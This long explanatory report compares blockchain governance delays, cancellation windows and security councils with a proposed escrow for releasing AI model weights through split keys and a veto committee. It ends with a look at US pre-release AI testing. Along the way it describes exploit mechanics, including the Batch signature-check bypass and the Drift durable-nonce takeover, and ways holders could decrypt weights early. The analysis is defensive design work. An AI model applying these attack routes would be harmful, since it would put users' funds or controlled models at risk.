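ChainSecurity, a smart contract auditing company, reported the problem to the Ethereum Foundation at 3:09 a.m. Pacific time on 15 January, about 41 hours before the switch. Five hours later, the Foundation asked it to publish the finding. Developers, node operators and security researchers then discussed it online and on a call, and decided at 12:08 p.m. to postpone the upgrade. The public announcement followed at 1:30 p.m.

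The decision to postpone did not stop the change by itself, because the operators' computers were still set to switch. Operators had to install a new version, return to an older one or set an option that delayed the switch. When Jameson announced the postponement, the new versions were still three or four hours away. If an operator was asleep or on holiday, their node would have switched to the new rules and could then have disagreed with the others about which transactions were valid. On the XRP Ledger a few validators can stop a change, but here nearly everyone who ran a node had to act.

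ChainSecurity and another security firm, Trail of Bits, searched the blockchain for vulnerable contracts and found none. Jameson explains that the developers postponed the upgrade anyway because they did not have enough time left to be confident. They did not ask anyone to prove that the upgrade would cause harm.

This was reasonable because a delay would do little harm compared with the possible loss. Even a one percent chance that some important contract was vulnerable justified postponing, as long as the possible loss was more than 100 times the harm from waiting.

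### Aave's cancelled proposals

Aave has probably stopped more honest mistakes than either blockchain, but much less is known about those mistakes. It cancelled nine proposals after they had passed their votes. These cancellations are the most direct evidence that a DAO's delay catches errors, although the number alone doesn't show why Aave cancelled the proposals.

Most of the nine cancelled proposals were probably not attacks. Feichtinger and colleagues' list of failed attempts to win or influence a vote includes none at Aave. Pahari and colleagues record that Aave's proposers can't cancel their own proposals. If they find a mistake, they have to ask the guardian to cancel, so some of the nine may have been cancelled at the proposer's request. Without the reasons for the cancellations, we can't tell from them how often a review during the delay finds a fault that the voters missed.

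### What it cost to wait

Few people lost anything when validators stopped the lending amendment, because nobody had deposited money in the vaults yet. Akinyele names three companies that planned to use the vaults. They had to wait, but could carry on with their existing business.

A change is easier to stop for a minor fault when delaying it does little harm. In February 2024 a bug led validators to withdraw their support from an amendment that would have added automated trading to the XRP Ledger. U.Today's *Major XRP Amendment in Serious Jeopardy* (2024) calls the bug "minor but significant" and reports that support had reached 85.7 percent before falling below the threshold. The validator Vet withdrew support partly to protect the ledger's reputation.

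States that had given up their own models in return for access would find a postponement much harder to accept.

### A second attempt

Stopping a change is also easier when everyone expects it to come back. Ethereum activated Constantinople about six weeks later, at the end of February, after its developers removed the rule that made storage cheaper.

The XRP Ledger has a standard procedure for stopping faulty changes. In September 2025 a community member testing a feature called Permission Delegation found that anyone could drain another account by charging fees to it. The ledger's developers advised validators to vote no and started work on a corrected version (*Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, 2025). They did the same in February 2026 with Batch, an amendment that lets users bundle several transactions into one.

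The corrected versions get new names. *Known Amendments*, the ledger's own list, shows Batch as removed or obsolete and BatchV1_1 as its replacement. Reusing a name for different code would cause a conflict, because servers with the old software would still connect the name with the old code. This reason appears in the list's entry on an older amendment, which developers had released before it was finished. The new name also means that votes for the faulty version don't count toward the corrected one.

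Programmers can often repair a faulty amendment by changing a few lines of code. A model that gives dangerous help may have no such fix, and the builder might have to retrain it or offer a weaker one. The people deciding whether to cancel would then have to weigh releasing the model against a long wait, rather than a delay of a few weeks.

### How much depended on luck

Batch had a much worse fault than Permission Delegation. XRPL Labs' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2026) explains that the code checked in turn whether each signer on a list had authorized the bundle. If it came to an account that did not exist on the ledger yet, it approved the whole list without checking the remaining signers. An attacker could put such an account first, add a forged signature for a victim, and drain the victim's account down to the minimum balance.

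The researcher Pranamya Keshkamat and an automated tool from the security company Cantina AI found the fault on 19 February. Several validators voted against Batch that evening, and four days later the developers released software that prevented its activation.

The two-week window alone would have been too short. The affected version of the software had come out on 28 or 29 January, three weeks before the discovery. If validators had supported Batch as soon as that version came out, the window would have ended around 12 February, and the fault would have been live for about a week before anyone reported it. Batch wasn't live because validators were slow to approve it and the developers had already held it back until a related fix could take effect.

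*XRP Lending Protocol Nears Milestone, 62.86% Potential Remains* (U.Today, 2026) reports that Ripple afterward promised stricter checks and said it was working toward formal verification of the ledger's riskiest parts. The lending case therefore depended less on luck than Batch did. Reviewers had been finding problems in the lending code for more than 21 months. If problems came to light at random over such a period, each would have about a two percent chance of being found in a given two weeks. But the final round of verification ended in time because the people responsible had planned it as a last check before activation.

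Nobody had planned ChainSecurity's report on Constantinople in that way. The Foundation had a standing offer of rewards for bug reports, and the approaching date may have encouraged researchers to look. But if the report had arrived two days later, the new rules would have been in force, and the developers would have had to search for vulnerable contracts while attackers did the same.

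## How long should the delay be, and who may skip it?

A longer delay gives watchers more time to stop bad changes, but it also slows every urgent repair. Once a faulty change has taken effect, its correction has to pass the same vote and wait in the same queue while the fault continues to cause damage.

### Proposal 62

Compound rewards its lenders and borrowers with COMP. Its voters approved Proposal 62, which set separate reward rates for the two groups, by 729,781 votes to none. It took effect on 29 September 2021. Compound (2021) reported in its newsletter that a bug in the new code let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

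Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that nobody had a control to switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP. Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, all that the paying contract held. But another contract kept refilling it, and Tally later estimated that about 480,000 COMP had been at risk.

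Within hours of the discovery, a developer called Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off the rewards. Some voters objected that it would also disrupt other services that collect rewards for their users. Proposal 63 passed, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October because of this objection. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without the side effect and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change.

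By then users had claimed roughly 363,000 COMP that they weren't owed. Leshner asked them to return it and keep ten percent as a reward. Fortune (2021) quotes him threatening to report the rest to the US tax authority as income. He soon dropped the threat. Users returned 163,000 COMP and kept about 200,000, which Tally valued at around $60 million.

More than half of the wrongful claims came after The Block's report, so a working off switch could have prevented much of the loss. A shorter timelock would have helped much less. The review period and the vote take up five of Compound's seven days, so the repair would have taken at least five days even without a timelock.

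Compound had a similar problem with a later update to the contract that supplies its prices. According to Rekt, that update made the market for ether unusable for a week.

### A power to pause

The most common way to skip the delay is a separate power to pause, which lets a small group halt part of a protocol immediately without changing anything else. A pause works only on functions that the designers thought might go wrong. In 2021, for example, Compound's guardian could pause new loans but not reward payments.

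A pause can also trap users. If a multisig can halt withdrawals for three days while a seven-day delay on an upgrade is running, users have only four days left to leave. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* compares how three Ethereum networks limit the power:

- **Scroll** lets a small multisig pause the network indefinitely. At first only a majority of its security council could lift the pause, so a minority could have kept the network frozen by refusing to sign. Scroll then gave a minority of the council the power to lift it.
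- **Optimism and its sister networks** have a pause that expires by itself.
- **Arbitrum** allows no pause without a majority of its council.

Automatic expiry seems the safest of these, because nobody has to cooperate to end the pause. L2BEAT advises networks with such a pause to account for its length when setting the delay on upgrades.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests an even easier trigger in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*. Any single council member could delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, so that the others have time to agree on a repair. An attacker with one stolen key could then delay everyone's withdrawals repeatedly, unless the number of members required rose with each use, as it does in Timelock Guard.

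After Proposal 62, a member of Compound's forum proposed letting the community roll back an approved change that turned out to be flawed. Restoring old code is less risky than installing new code, because the old code has already run with real money. But a rollback wouldn't recover the COMP that users had claimed, and the old code might not work with records that the new version had changed.

### Different waits for different changes

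Protocols can also set the longest delays for the most dangerous actions. Arbitrum has one timelock for treasury payments and another for upgrades, which can replace any contract, including those that hold users' assets. Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes, reproduces a proposal to lengthen only the upgrade delay, from three days to eight.

A system can also shorten the delay when a second check makes up for the shorter wait. On Base, withdrawals backed by one kind of proof wait five days, while those backed by two kinds wait one day, according to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*.

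Aztec, a network designed for private transactions, had a 30-day delay on governance decisions. *Transfer Rollup Ownership to a Gating Contract* criticizes the delay for slowing upgrades while still leaving users little time to leave, because voters could change the contracts that users needed to exit. It argues that the delay could be shorter if nobody could change those contracts. The Defiant reports that Aztec has since gone further and given up ownership of the main contract, so nobody can repair it or change it against users' wishes.

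### Security councils

Arbitrum, Optimism, Base, Scroll and Aztec are rollups, networks that process transactions away from Ethereum but post the data and results there. Users' deposits sit in contracts on Ethereum, and a proof system checks the results before anyone can withdraw. A bug in these contracts could cost users all their deposits within hours. Many rollups therefore have a security council that can replace the code without waiting for the delay to pass.

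L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* rates rollups in three stages by how much users have to trust the people who control them. At Stage 0, a few people control the network. Stage 1 requires that users have at least seven days to exit before any upgrade from outside the council. The council may upgrade at once, but it needs at least eight members, and 75 percent of them must agree. Members should come from different companies and jurisdictions, and their names or pseudonyms must be public. L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organization as one.

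At Stage 2, users must have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, even one that the DAO has approved. The council may act immediately only when the contracts themselves detect an error, such as two proof systems contradicting each other. The stages measure who has power over a network, not whether its code works. L2BEAT warns that a team can easily launch a very unsafe project that meets the Stage 2 rules.

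Most networks give users much less protection than this. IPTF, a guide to building private systems on Ethereum, cites a 2025 study in which 86 percent of 129 such projects allowed instant upgrades, leaving users no time to exit.

Arbitrum's DAO elects a 12-member council, according to the DAO's documentation. Nine members can upgrade the contracts with no delay, while an upgrade through the DAO takes about 17 days and eight hours, according to Nadcab, a blockchain development company. That total matches the sum of three waits: eight days in the timelock on Arbitrum, six days and eight hours for the decision to reach Ethereum, and three days in a second timelock there. A user's withdrawal also takes six days and eight hours, so users have about 11 days to notice the upgrade and start withdrawing.

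Arbitrum tries to make sure its Security Council can act quickly. *Security Council Members* asks members to live in different time zones, stay reachable, use a hardware wallet reserved for this role and take part in drills. They must also publish a report after acting.

### The fastest route sets the guarantee

A person who wants to change a protocol will use the quickest route available. Arbitrum users get more than 17 days' notice of changes made by voters but none of changes made by nine council members, so they can rely on the notice period only as far as they can trust the council.

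After a thief stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a protocol that issues a token backed by staked ether, Arbitrum's council used its emergency power in April 2026 to freeze 30,766 ether of the proceeds. The frozen ether was worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council changed a contract on Ethereum, used it to move the ether to a frozen address and restored the original code in a single step. Only a further governance decision can release the ether.

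The contracts do not limit this power to thieves, whose money few people will object to freezing. The council could have moved an honest user's funds without warning.

Buterin's model helps show when a fast route is worth having. He gives each council member an independent ten percent chance of failing, which means both signing what they shouldn't and not signing what they should. The council needs six of its eight members to correct faulty code, and there is a 3.8 percent chance that three or more fail and prevent this. There is about a 0.0023 percent chance that six or more fail, which would let the council impose a harmful change by itself. Without a council, users are in danger whenever the code is faulty. By these figures, the council makes users safer if the chance of a serious fault in the code is above about one in 41,000, as it is for almost any new software.

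Buterin warns that members can also fail together, because someone may coerce or hack them all in the same way. If the chance of that is one percent, the council makes users safer only when the code has more than about a one-in-96 chance of a serious fault. A new network's code may well be that risky, but the code of a network that has held billions of dollars safely for years probably isn't. The case for the fast route therefore weakens as the code matures, and L2BEAT's stages follow the same logic.

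In the hypothetical escrow for AI weights, nobody should be able to skip the delay before a release, because a release can't be undone.

### Thefts where nothing had to wait

UPCX and Drift both lost money through administrator powers that had no delay. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* reports that UPCX lost $70 million in April 2025 through a single compromised wallet that controlled upgrades. The paper is a preprint, and its details need confirmation from a second source.

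The evidence on Drift is better. Drift said an attacker used "durable nonces" to take over its Security Council's administrative powers on 1 April 2026 (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*). A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within a minute or two. A durable nonce keeps it valid until someone uses it, so an attacker can collect signatures in advance and submit the transaction later. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, attributes the theft to North Korean actors who deceived people at the company.

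Any two of the council's five members could take administrative action with immediate effect, according to BlockSec. QuillAudits, a firm that sells audits and monitoring, reports that Drift moved its council to this arrangement on 27 March, five days before the theft. It is less certain whether the council had a delay before then.

If each member had Buterin's ten percent chance of failing, two or more of the five would fail in about 8 percent of cases, roughly 3,500 times the chance that six of eight would. A higher threshold would have made the theft harder, and even a one-day delay would have given the other members a chance to cancel the takeover.

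### A lower bound on the window

L2BEAT sets one of its minimum periods by adding up the time people need for each step. Some rollups accept a result unless someone proves it wrong within a challenge period, which L2BEAT required to last at least seven days. It allowed six days for noticing and undoing a takeover of Ethereum itself, and one for submitting and arguing the proof.

In April 2026 L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* reduced the minimum delay for Stage 1 networks to five days. One day allows for an attacker who pays to keep the proof off the blockchain. The other four allow for network failures, and are eight times the 12 hours that Buterin had suggested based on Ethereum's worst incidents. L2BEAT no longer requires Stage 1 networks to withstand a takeover of Ethereum, partly because these networks already accept a more likely danger, a council that can upgrade them immediately.

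The same method works for a cancellation window. If *N* is the time to notice a queued action, *U* the time to understand it, *S* the time to collect signatures and *m* a safety margin, the window *W* should be at least *m* × (*N* + *U* + *S*).

Suppose an action is queued in the evening and watchers don't see it until the next morning, so *N* is 12 hours. Ethereum's developers decided to postpone the Constantinople upgrade nine hours after ChainSecurity's report, so nine hours is a reasonable value for *U*. If some signers are asleep or travelling, *S* might be another 12 hours. The total is 33 hours, so a one-day delay is too short even if nothing goes wrong. Compound's two-day delay leaves 15 hours to spare. With a safety factor of two, the window should be 66 hours, or almost three days.

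BlockSec reached LootDAO's contributors within two hours. Arbitrum's council took about two days to freeze the money stolen from KelpDAO, even though it had no delay to wait out. The theft was on 18 April and the freeze came shortly before midnight on 20 April, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. The council had to devise a way to freeze the money, whereas a guardian only has to sign a cancellation, so most cancellations would probably take less than two days. But if nobody checks the queue from Friday evening until Monday morning, *N* alone is 60 hours and the total is 81, longer than a three-day window. Paying someone to watch the queue at weekends is better than making every change wait longer.

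A window twice the median response time can still be too short. Suppose the total response time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 33 hours and lies between half and twice that in about two-thirds of cases. A 66-hour window would then be long enough only 84 percent of the time. The table lists other windows and the time a repair would take under Compound's rules, which add five days for the review and the vote.

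| Window | Cancellation arrives in time | Shortest time for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 6 days |
| 2 days | 71% | 7 days |
| 3 days | 87% | 8 days |
| 7 days | 99% | 12 days |
| 14 days | 99.96% | 19 days |

Lengthening the window from two days to seven prevents about 28 more late cancellations in every 100 attacks. If each attack would take $25 million, as Humpy's last proposal at Compound would have, this saves about $7 million per attack, but it also adds five days to every urgent repair. If faults that need urgent repair are as common as attacks, the longer window is better only when such a fault costs less than about $1.4 million a day. Proposal 62 cost Compound almost $7 million a day on average, so the shorter window would have been better there. If Compound had been able to pause the payments within hours, the repair could have waited and the longer window would have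 been better.

These figures concern cancellation only. Leaving can take much longer, which is why Lido's delay is variable. *Beyond Stage 2* argues that even 30 days can be too short for some rollup users, because leaving may cost too much, the applications that hold their money may restrict withdrawals, and there may be no trustworthy way to withdraw tokens created on the rollup.

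## How could AI weights be released automatically yet remain stoppable?

Researchers have proposed several ways for states to share advanced AI models or lock them up. In most of them, the weights stay where they are until somebody approves a transfer, whereas a timelock would release them unless somebody objected.

### What researchers have proposed

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) contains the closest proposal, "model locking", as part of a plan for halting dangerous AI training. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer could test the model, but nobody could run it outside approved facilities until an oversight body issued a decryption key. That body could be a regulator, a treaty organization or a group of safety evaluators, and release could require several parties' joint approval. Because the model stays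 locked if they do nothing, the scheme protects the public from a careless release, but it doesn't assure a state that has been promised the weights that it will receive them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines a joint project in which the United States and its allies train a model. Member countries could use it over the internet, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Inspectors would check that the recipients did not copy the model further or retrain it for dangerous purposes. Belfield compares this to shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. Abecassis and colleagues would let the founding members of their proposed partnership choose between licensing, central hosting and open publication.

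*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes an escrow for money or computing power rather than model weights. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival.

A search of research papers found no proposal that releases weights by default and lets somebody cancel the release within a fixed window, though one may exist elsewhere. The design below is therefore this reference's own, assembled from published parts.

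### Why a contract can guard tokens but not a key

A timelock contract can enforce a delay on tokens because tokens exist only as entries in the ledger, and the computers that keep the ledger reject any transfer that the contract's code doesn't allow. Model weights are an ordinary file, so the contract can't stop anyone who has a copy from using it.

If the file is encrypted, the key has to be kept secret instead. A contract can't do that, because anyone who runs a node can read its stored values, even those a programmer marked "private". *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes systems that let contracts apply rules to encrypted data, but these systems need somebody outside the ledger to know the secret.

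The contract can only record whether a release is "queued", "cancelled" or "ready". The institutions that hold shares of the key have to check that record and withhold their shares until the status is "ready". *Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (2025) describes a similar system for keeping ballots secret. Its contract stores the holders' public keys and the data needed to check their shares, while the holders keep the shares themselves. At the agreed time the holders publish their shares, and once enough are out, anyone can decrypt the ballots and verify the result.

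A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which is far too much for a blockchain. The builder can instead encrypt that file with a 32-byte key, store copies of the encrypted file in many places, and split only the key.

### Encryption that opens with time alone

One way to guarantee release is to encrypt the key so that it becomes readable on a certain date without anyone having to decide. A time-lock puzzle hides the key behind a long calculation whose steps must run one after another, so adding computers doesn't speed it up. The sender can only estimate how long a recipient will take, as *ETHTID* (2021) points out, and a recipient with a faster chip can open the file sooner.

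Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) published a more precise method that uses the League of Entropy, a network of organizations that jointly runs a public source of random numbers. Time is divided into numbered intervals, currently three seconds long, and the network signs each interval's number. That signature is also the decryption key for anything encrypted to that interval. A builder could publish a model file today, encrypted to noon on a particular day in 2028.

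Nobody could then cancel the release. The signature for an interval opens every file locked to that interval, so the network could hold back one model only by withholding the signature from all its other users. The operators might not know that the model was among those files. *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026) likewise describes time-lock puzzles as irrevocable once generated.

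Recalling the encrypted file before the release date doesn't work either. According to *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries* (2026), no classical scheme can make encryption revocable, because the recipient can copy the file, return the original and decrypt the copy later. A quantum scheme could in principle, because a quantum state can't be copied perfectly. But the recipient would have to keep the state intact until the release date, and quantum memories are far from able to store one for weeks.

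This method still requires trust in people, because a large enough group of the network's operators could compute a future signature early and open the file. NIST, the US standards agency, hosts a talk that states this assumption: the scheme replaces a single trusted authority with a network of parties, any of whom may be malicious.

### One committee that decrypts on schedule

The builder could instead split the key among nine institutions, so that any six can decrypt the weights together. On the agreed date, the holders publish their shares unless a danger has come to light. Four refusals are enough to stop the release. *ETHTID* mentions two projects from 2018, Kill Cord and Kimono, that combined split secrets with Ethereum contracts.

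This is simple, but an institution that refuses to publish its share looks the same as one that forgets to. Suppose the date passes and only five shares appear. The states waiting for the model can see which four institutions have published nothing, but not whether those four found a danger, lost their keys, or gave in to the builder's government. Institutions can therefore block the release without presenting evidence or admitting that they blocked it.

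The committee also needs two unrelated skills. Keeping a key safe for years suits a national archive or a central bank, while judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists with access to secret information.

### A release committee and a veto committee

These jobs can go to different people. In the two-committee design, nine release holders have shares of the key, and any six of them can decrypt the weights. Seven veto members have no shares, but any three of them can sign a cancellation. The release holders' only duty is to publish their shares when the contract's status is "ready" and withhold them otherwise, without judging the model.

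A holder that withholds its share from a release marked "ready" is clearly breaking its agreement, and the other parties can sue or replace it. Three veto members who cancel a release must sign their names to the cancellation. In DeFi terms, the veto committee is a guardian, and the release holders resemble executors, except that nobody else can act in their place.

Cryptography can't make the cancellation work without the holders' cooperation, because a key can depend on somebody doing something, such as contributing a share, but not on nobody having objected. Somebody who can read the record therefore has to confirm that it contains no cancellation. The designers could instead give the veto committee a share that every decryption needs, but its members would then have to act for the release to happen, and a committee that stopped meeting would block it for good.

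Holders could automate that check by each locking their share in a tamper-resistant device that publishes it once the ledger shows "ready". Staff would then not need to act on release day. The device would need to check several independent copies of the ledger, or an attacker could give it a false one. It would also need to resist tampering by its owner, which may be a government laboratory with good engineers.

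| Design | Who can block | Who can release early | What silence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | Nobody, unless the network stops serving all its users | A quorum of the network's operators, or the owner of a very fast computer if the lock is a puzzle | The weights come out |
| One committee, 6 of 9 | Any four holders, without giving a reason | Any six holders | Four silent holders block the release |
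| Release committee (6 of 9) and veto committee (3 of 7) | Any three veto members, by signing; any four holders, by breaking their agreement | Any six holders | If the veto members are silent, the release goes ahead; four silent holders still block it |

Only the two-committee design makes cancellation a deliberate, public act and still releases the weights if nobody objects. Its weakness is that it relies on nine institutions to keep their promises.

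### From trigger to release

Suppose an agreement promises its member states a model's weights one year after the builder starts selling access, which falls on 1 March 2028. A date is a convenient trigger because the contract can check it without outside input. If the trigger were the builder cutting off a member's access, somebody would have to certify the cut-off, because a contract can't detect on its own whether an outside service works.

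Before the year begins, the builder encrypts the weights and gives each of the nine holders a copy of the encrypted file and a share of the key. The contract records the public keys of both committees, the length of the window and the hashes that identify the file.

At noon on 1 March 2028, an official from one of the member states calls the contract, which anyone may do. The contract checks the date, records the release as "queued" and sets the cancellation window to end at noon on 15 April, 45 days later. During the window, the veto members examine any evidence from the year of commercial use and run their own tests, for which 45 days may or may not be long enough.

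If three of them sign a cancellation, the record changes to "cancelled" and the holders keep their shares secret. If only two sign, the record automatically changes to "ready" at noon on 15 April, and the holders start publishing their shares. Suppose five shares have been published by one o'clock, and the sixth appears at 19:40 because one institution's duty officer was away. Anyone can then combine the six shares, recover the key and decrypt the file, even if the other three are never published.

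### Six holders who don't wait

Six release holders can decrypt the model whenever they like, without using the ledger. They can exchange shares privately a week after receiving them and decrypt the file while the contract still shows the release as waiting for its date. The veto committee could not prevent this by cancelling the scheduled release.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), which uses the same kind of encryption for voting, guarantees that an attacker who corrupts fewer members than the threshold learns nothing before the release time. With a threshold of six, the guarantee covers up to five corrupt holders, but not six.

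Any six of the nine holders could do it, which makes 84 possible groups. Raising the threshold to eight leaves only nine groups, but any two holders could then block the release. As with a guardian, choosing holders who are independent of each other is better protection.

A second layer of encryption would also help. The builder could first encrypt the weights so that only the member states can read them, then encrypt the result with the committee's key. Six corrupt holders could remove only the outer layer, and would need a member state's help to read the weights. This would protect the model well against criminals who bribe or hack the holders, but less well against a member state that wants its copy early.

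### An outage during the window

Suppose the ledger stops working on 10 April and starts again on 17 April. If the contract measures the window by calendar date, the window ends during the outage. The record changes to "ready" as soon as the ledger is back, and the veto members have lost their last five days to cancel.

The contract can count the days on which the ledger works, although it can't detect an outage while one is happening. Anyone may send it a short message each day, and the window ends only after the contract has received a message on 45 days. It would have counted 40 such days by 10 April. The remaining five would start when the ledger came back, and the window would end on 22 April. Postponing is safer because the holders can still release the weights later but can't undo an early release.

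Someone could also block only the cancellation while the ledger keeps running. The holders should therefore accept a cancellation by any route, including email or courier, if it has three valid signatures, which they can check without the ledger. At least four holders must receive and honor it, because the other five can't complete the key. The holders should probably wait a day after "ready" and ask each other whether anyone has received a cancellation.

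An attacker could also exploit automatic extensions to delay the release repeatedly by interrupting the network. A limit of, say, 30 extra days in total would prevent that. Once those days ran out, the holders would rely on signed messages alone, and a holder that couldn't be reached at all would keep its share until it had caught up.

### A cancellation that comes too late

In the example, the key became public at 19:40 on 15 April, so a third veto signature at 21:00 would come too late to stop the release. The contract should reject the signature and show the model as released. Otherwise the record would show "cancelled" for a file that anyone can open, the same fault that reviewers found in RAAC's contracts. Officials might then delay their emergency response.

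A cancellation at three in the afternoon is harder to deal with. Five of the six shares needed are already public and the encrypted file still exists, so any one of the four remaining holders can complete the key, that day or ten years later. If each holder has a one percent chance per year of leaking its share, and the leaks are independent, the chance that the model gets out within ten years is about 33 percent. If the cancellation had come before any share was public, the chance would have been about 0.005 percent.

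The holders can avoid most of this by publishing in two steps. Each first posts a signed statement that it is ready, which reveals nothing about its share. Once at least six have done so, and not before, they all publish their shares within a few minutes of each other. A cancellation can still arrive while the shares are being published, but that period lasts minutes instead of the nearly seven hours in the example.

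After a cancellation that is meant to be permanent, the holders should destroy their shares. If no shares are public, it is enough for four of the nine holders to destroy every copy of theirs, though nobody can prove that they kept none.

### Is the escrowed file the model that was tested?

Nobody can tell by looking at an encrypted file whether it contains the promised model. A builder that regrets its promise could deposit a damaged file, or an older and weaker model. It could also deposit, perhaps by mistake, a more dangerous version than the one the testers examined.

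First, the testers publish a hash of the weights they test. Anyone who decrypts the released file can compute its hash and compare the two.

By then the weights have been released, so the comparison comes too late to prevent a mistake. The parties need to check the file before the year starts, by rehearsing the decryption on a sealed computer. Six holders enter their shares, and the computer decrypts the file and reports only whether its hash matches the one the testers published. The operators then wipe the computer. The rehearsal also shows that the shares work.

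All sides have to trust that computer, since for a few minutes it contains both the key and the model. A data center that rival states verify together, and that can run computations without revealing their contents, would suit this purpose. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose one in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved, to show that the model under evaluation is the one in use. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They also note that physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready, so inspectors could guard an ordinary computer instead.

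A matching hash covers only the exact file. If the builder rounds the weights to save space, the hash changes and the testers have to start again, even though the model behaves almost the same. The hash also doesn't cover the filters that commercial services usually put around a model to block dangerous questions. These filters don't come with the weights, so the testers have to examine the model without them, including what somebody could turn it into with further training.

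The hash also doesn't show that the escrowed model is the one the builder sells. To show that, Scher and Thiergart's comparison between evaluation and deployment would have to cover the commercial service too. Member states could make a cruder check during the rehearsal by asking the escrowed model and the commercial service the same questions and comparing the answers, though filters and random variation would make the result less reliable.

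### How weights differ from funds

When tokens are stolen, the ledger shows the transfer and the owner no longer has them, but copying weights leaves the original in place. If six holders secretly decrypted the model early, the member states might learn of it only when the model turned up in use.

Tokens can also sometimes be frozen or recovered for a while after a theft or mistaken payment. Arbitrum's council froze ether two days after a theft, and Compound got back almost half of the COMP it had wrongly paid out. Published weights can't be frozen or recovered this way. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists as a separate risk that developers can no longer shut a model down once its weights are public, whether through a release or a leak. Licences do little to make up for this loss of control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's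 published models were used for military purposes despite a licence that prohibited it.

Giving the weights only to member states, as Belfield suggests for allies, would limit the number of copies, but those copies still couldn't be recalled. If each of twelve states had a two percent chance per year of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 22 percent.

People whom a released model might harm can't exit, but they can use the window to prepare. If the model is dangerous because it can find flaws in software, 45 days is enough time to repair many of them, provided that the veto committee tells the software's maintainers what it has found. The window would then be useful even if the committee let the release go ahead.

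Patell and Guest worry that a state with powerful AI might take its escrowed assets back by force, and suggest that the third party could destroy them as soon as it noticed the attempt. An AI builder, though, has no need to take escrowed weights back, because it still has its own copy. Its government might want to prevent the release, and would only have to stop four of the nine holders to do so. No more than three holders should therefore be within reach of any one government's courts or police.

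A model can be recalled only if its file is never handed over. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes methods for sharing control of a model, such as giving each party a different part of its parameters, so that it runs only when all of them agree. Any party could stop a dangerous model at once by withdrawing, but it could also stop a harmless one, which is the cut-off the states wanted to be protected from. A model that needed only six of nine parties would be harder to cut off, but six parties would have to cooperate every time somebody used it, whereas a release needs their cooperation only once.

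## Could a dangerous model be recognised before the window closes?

The veto members in the escrow design have 45 days to examine a model that customers have already used for a year. US government testers get at most 30 days, usually before the model has any customers. The testers' record gives some idea of what people can learn about a model in a few weeks.

### Testing before release in the United States

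The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the standards agency NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Under the new agreements, CAISI may test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). The version without safeguards is the relevant one for a release of weights.

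CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is badly equipped for this work. It has no permanent director. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts it at $15 million. By August 2026 the center had stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how long its recent tests took or what they missed.

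President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a second route. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

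The order gives testers early access to a model but no power to stop its release, and it rules out using this section to create any mandatory license or permit. If testers found on the 29th day that a model could break into power stations, they could only warn the developer and press it to wait. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only", and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may well feel unable to refuse.

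### The exemption for open weights

The White House finished its framework for AI reviews in early August and exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies they were considering extending it to open models.

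The exemption probably has more to do with price and competition from China than with safety, because an open release is the only kind that nobody can reverse. The exemption would make some sense if open models were always weaker than closed ones, but a model released from escrow would be a former frontier model and might be well above the threshold.

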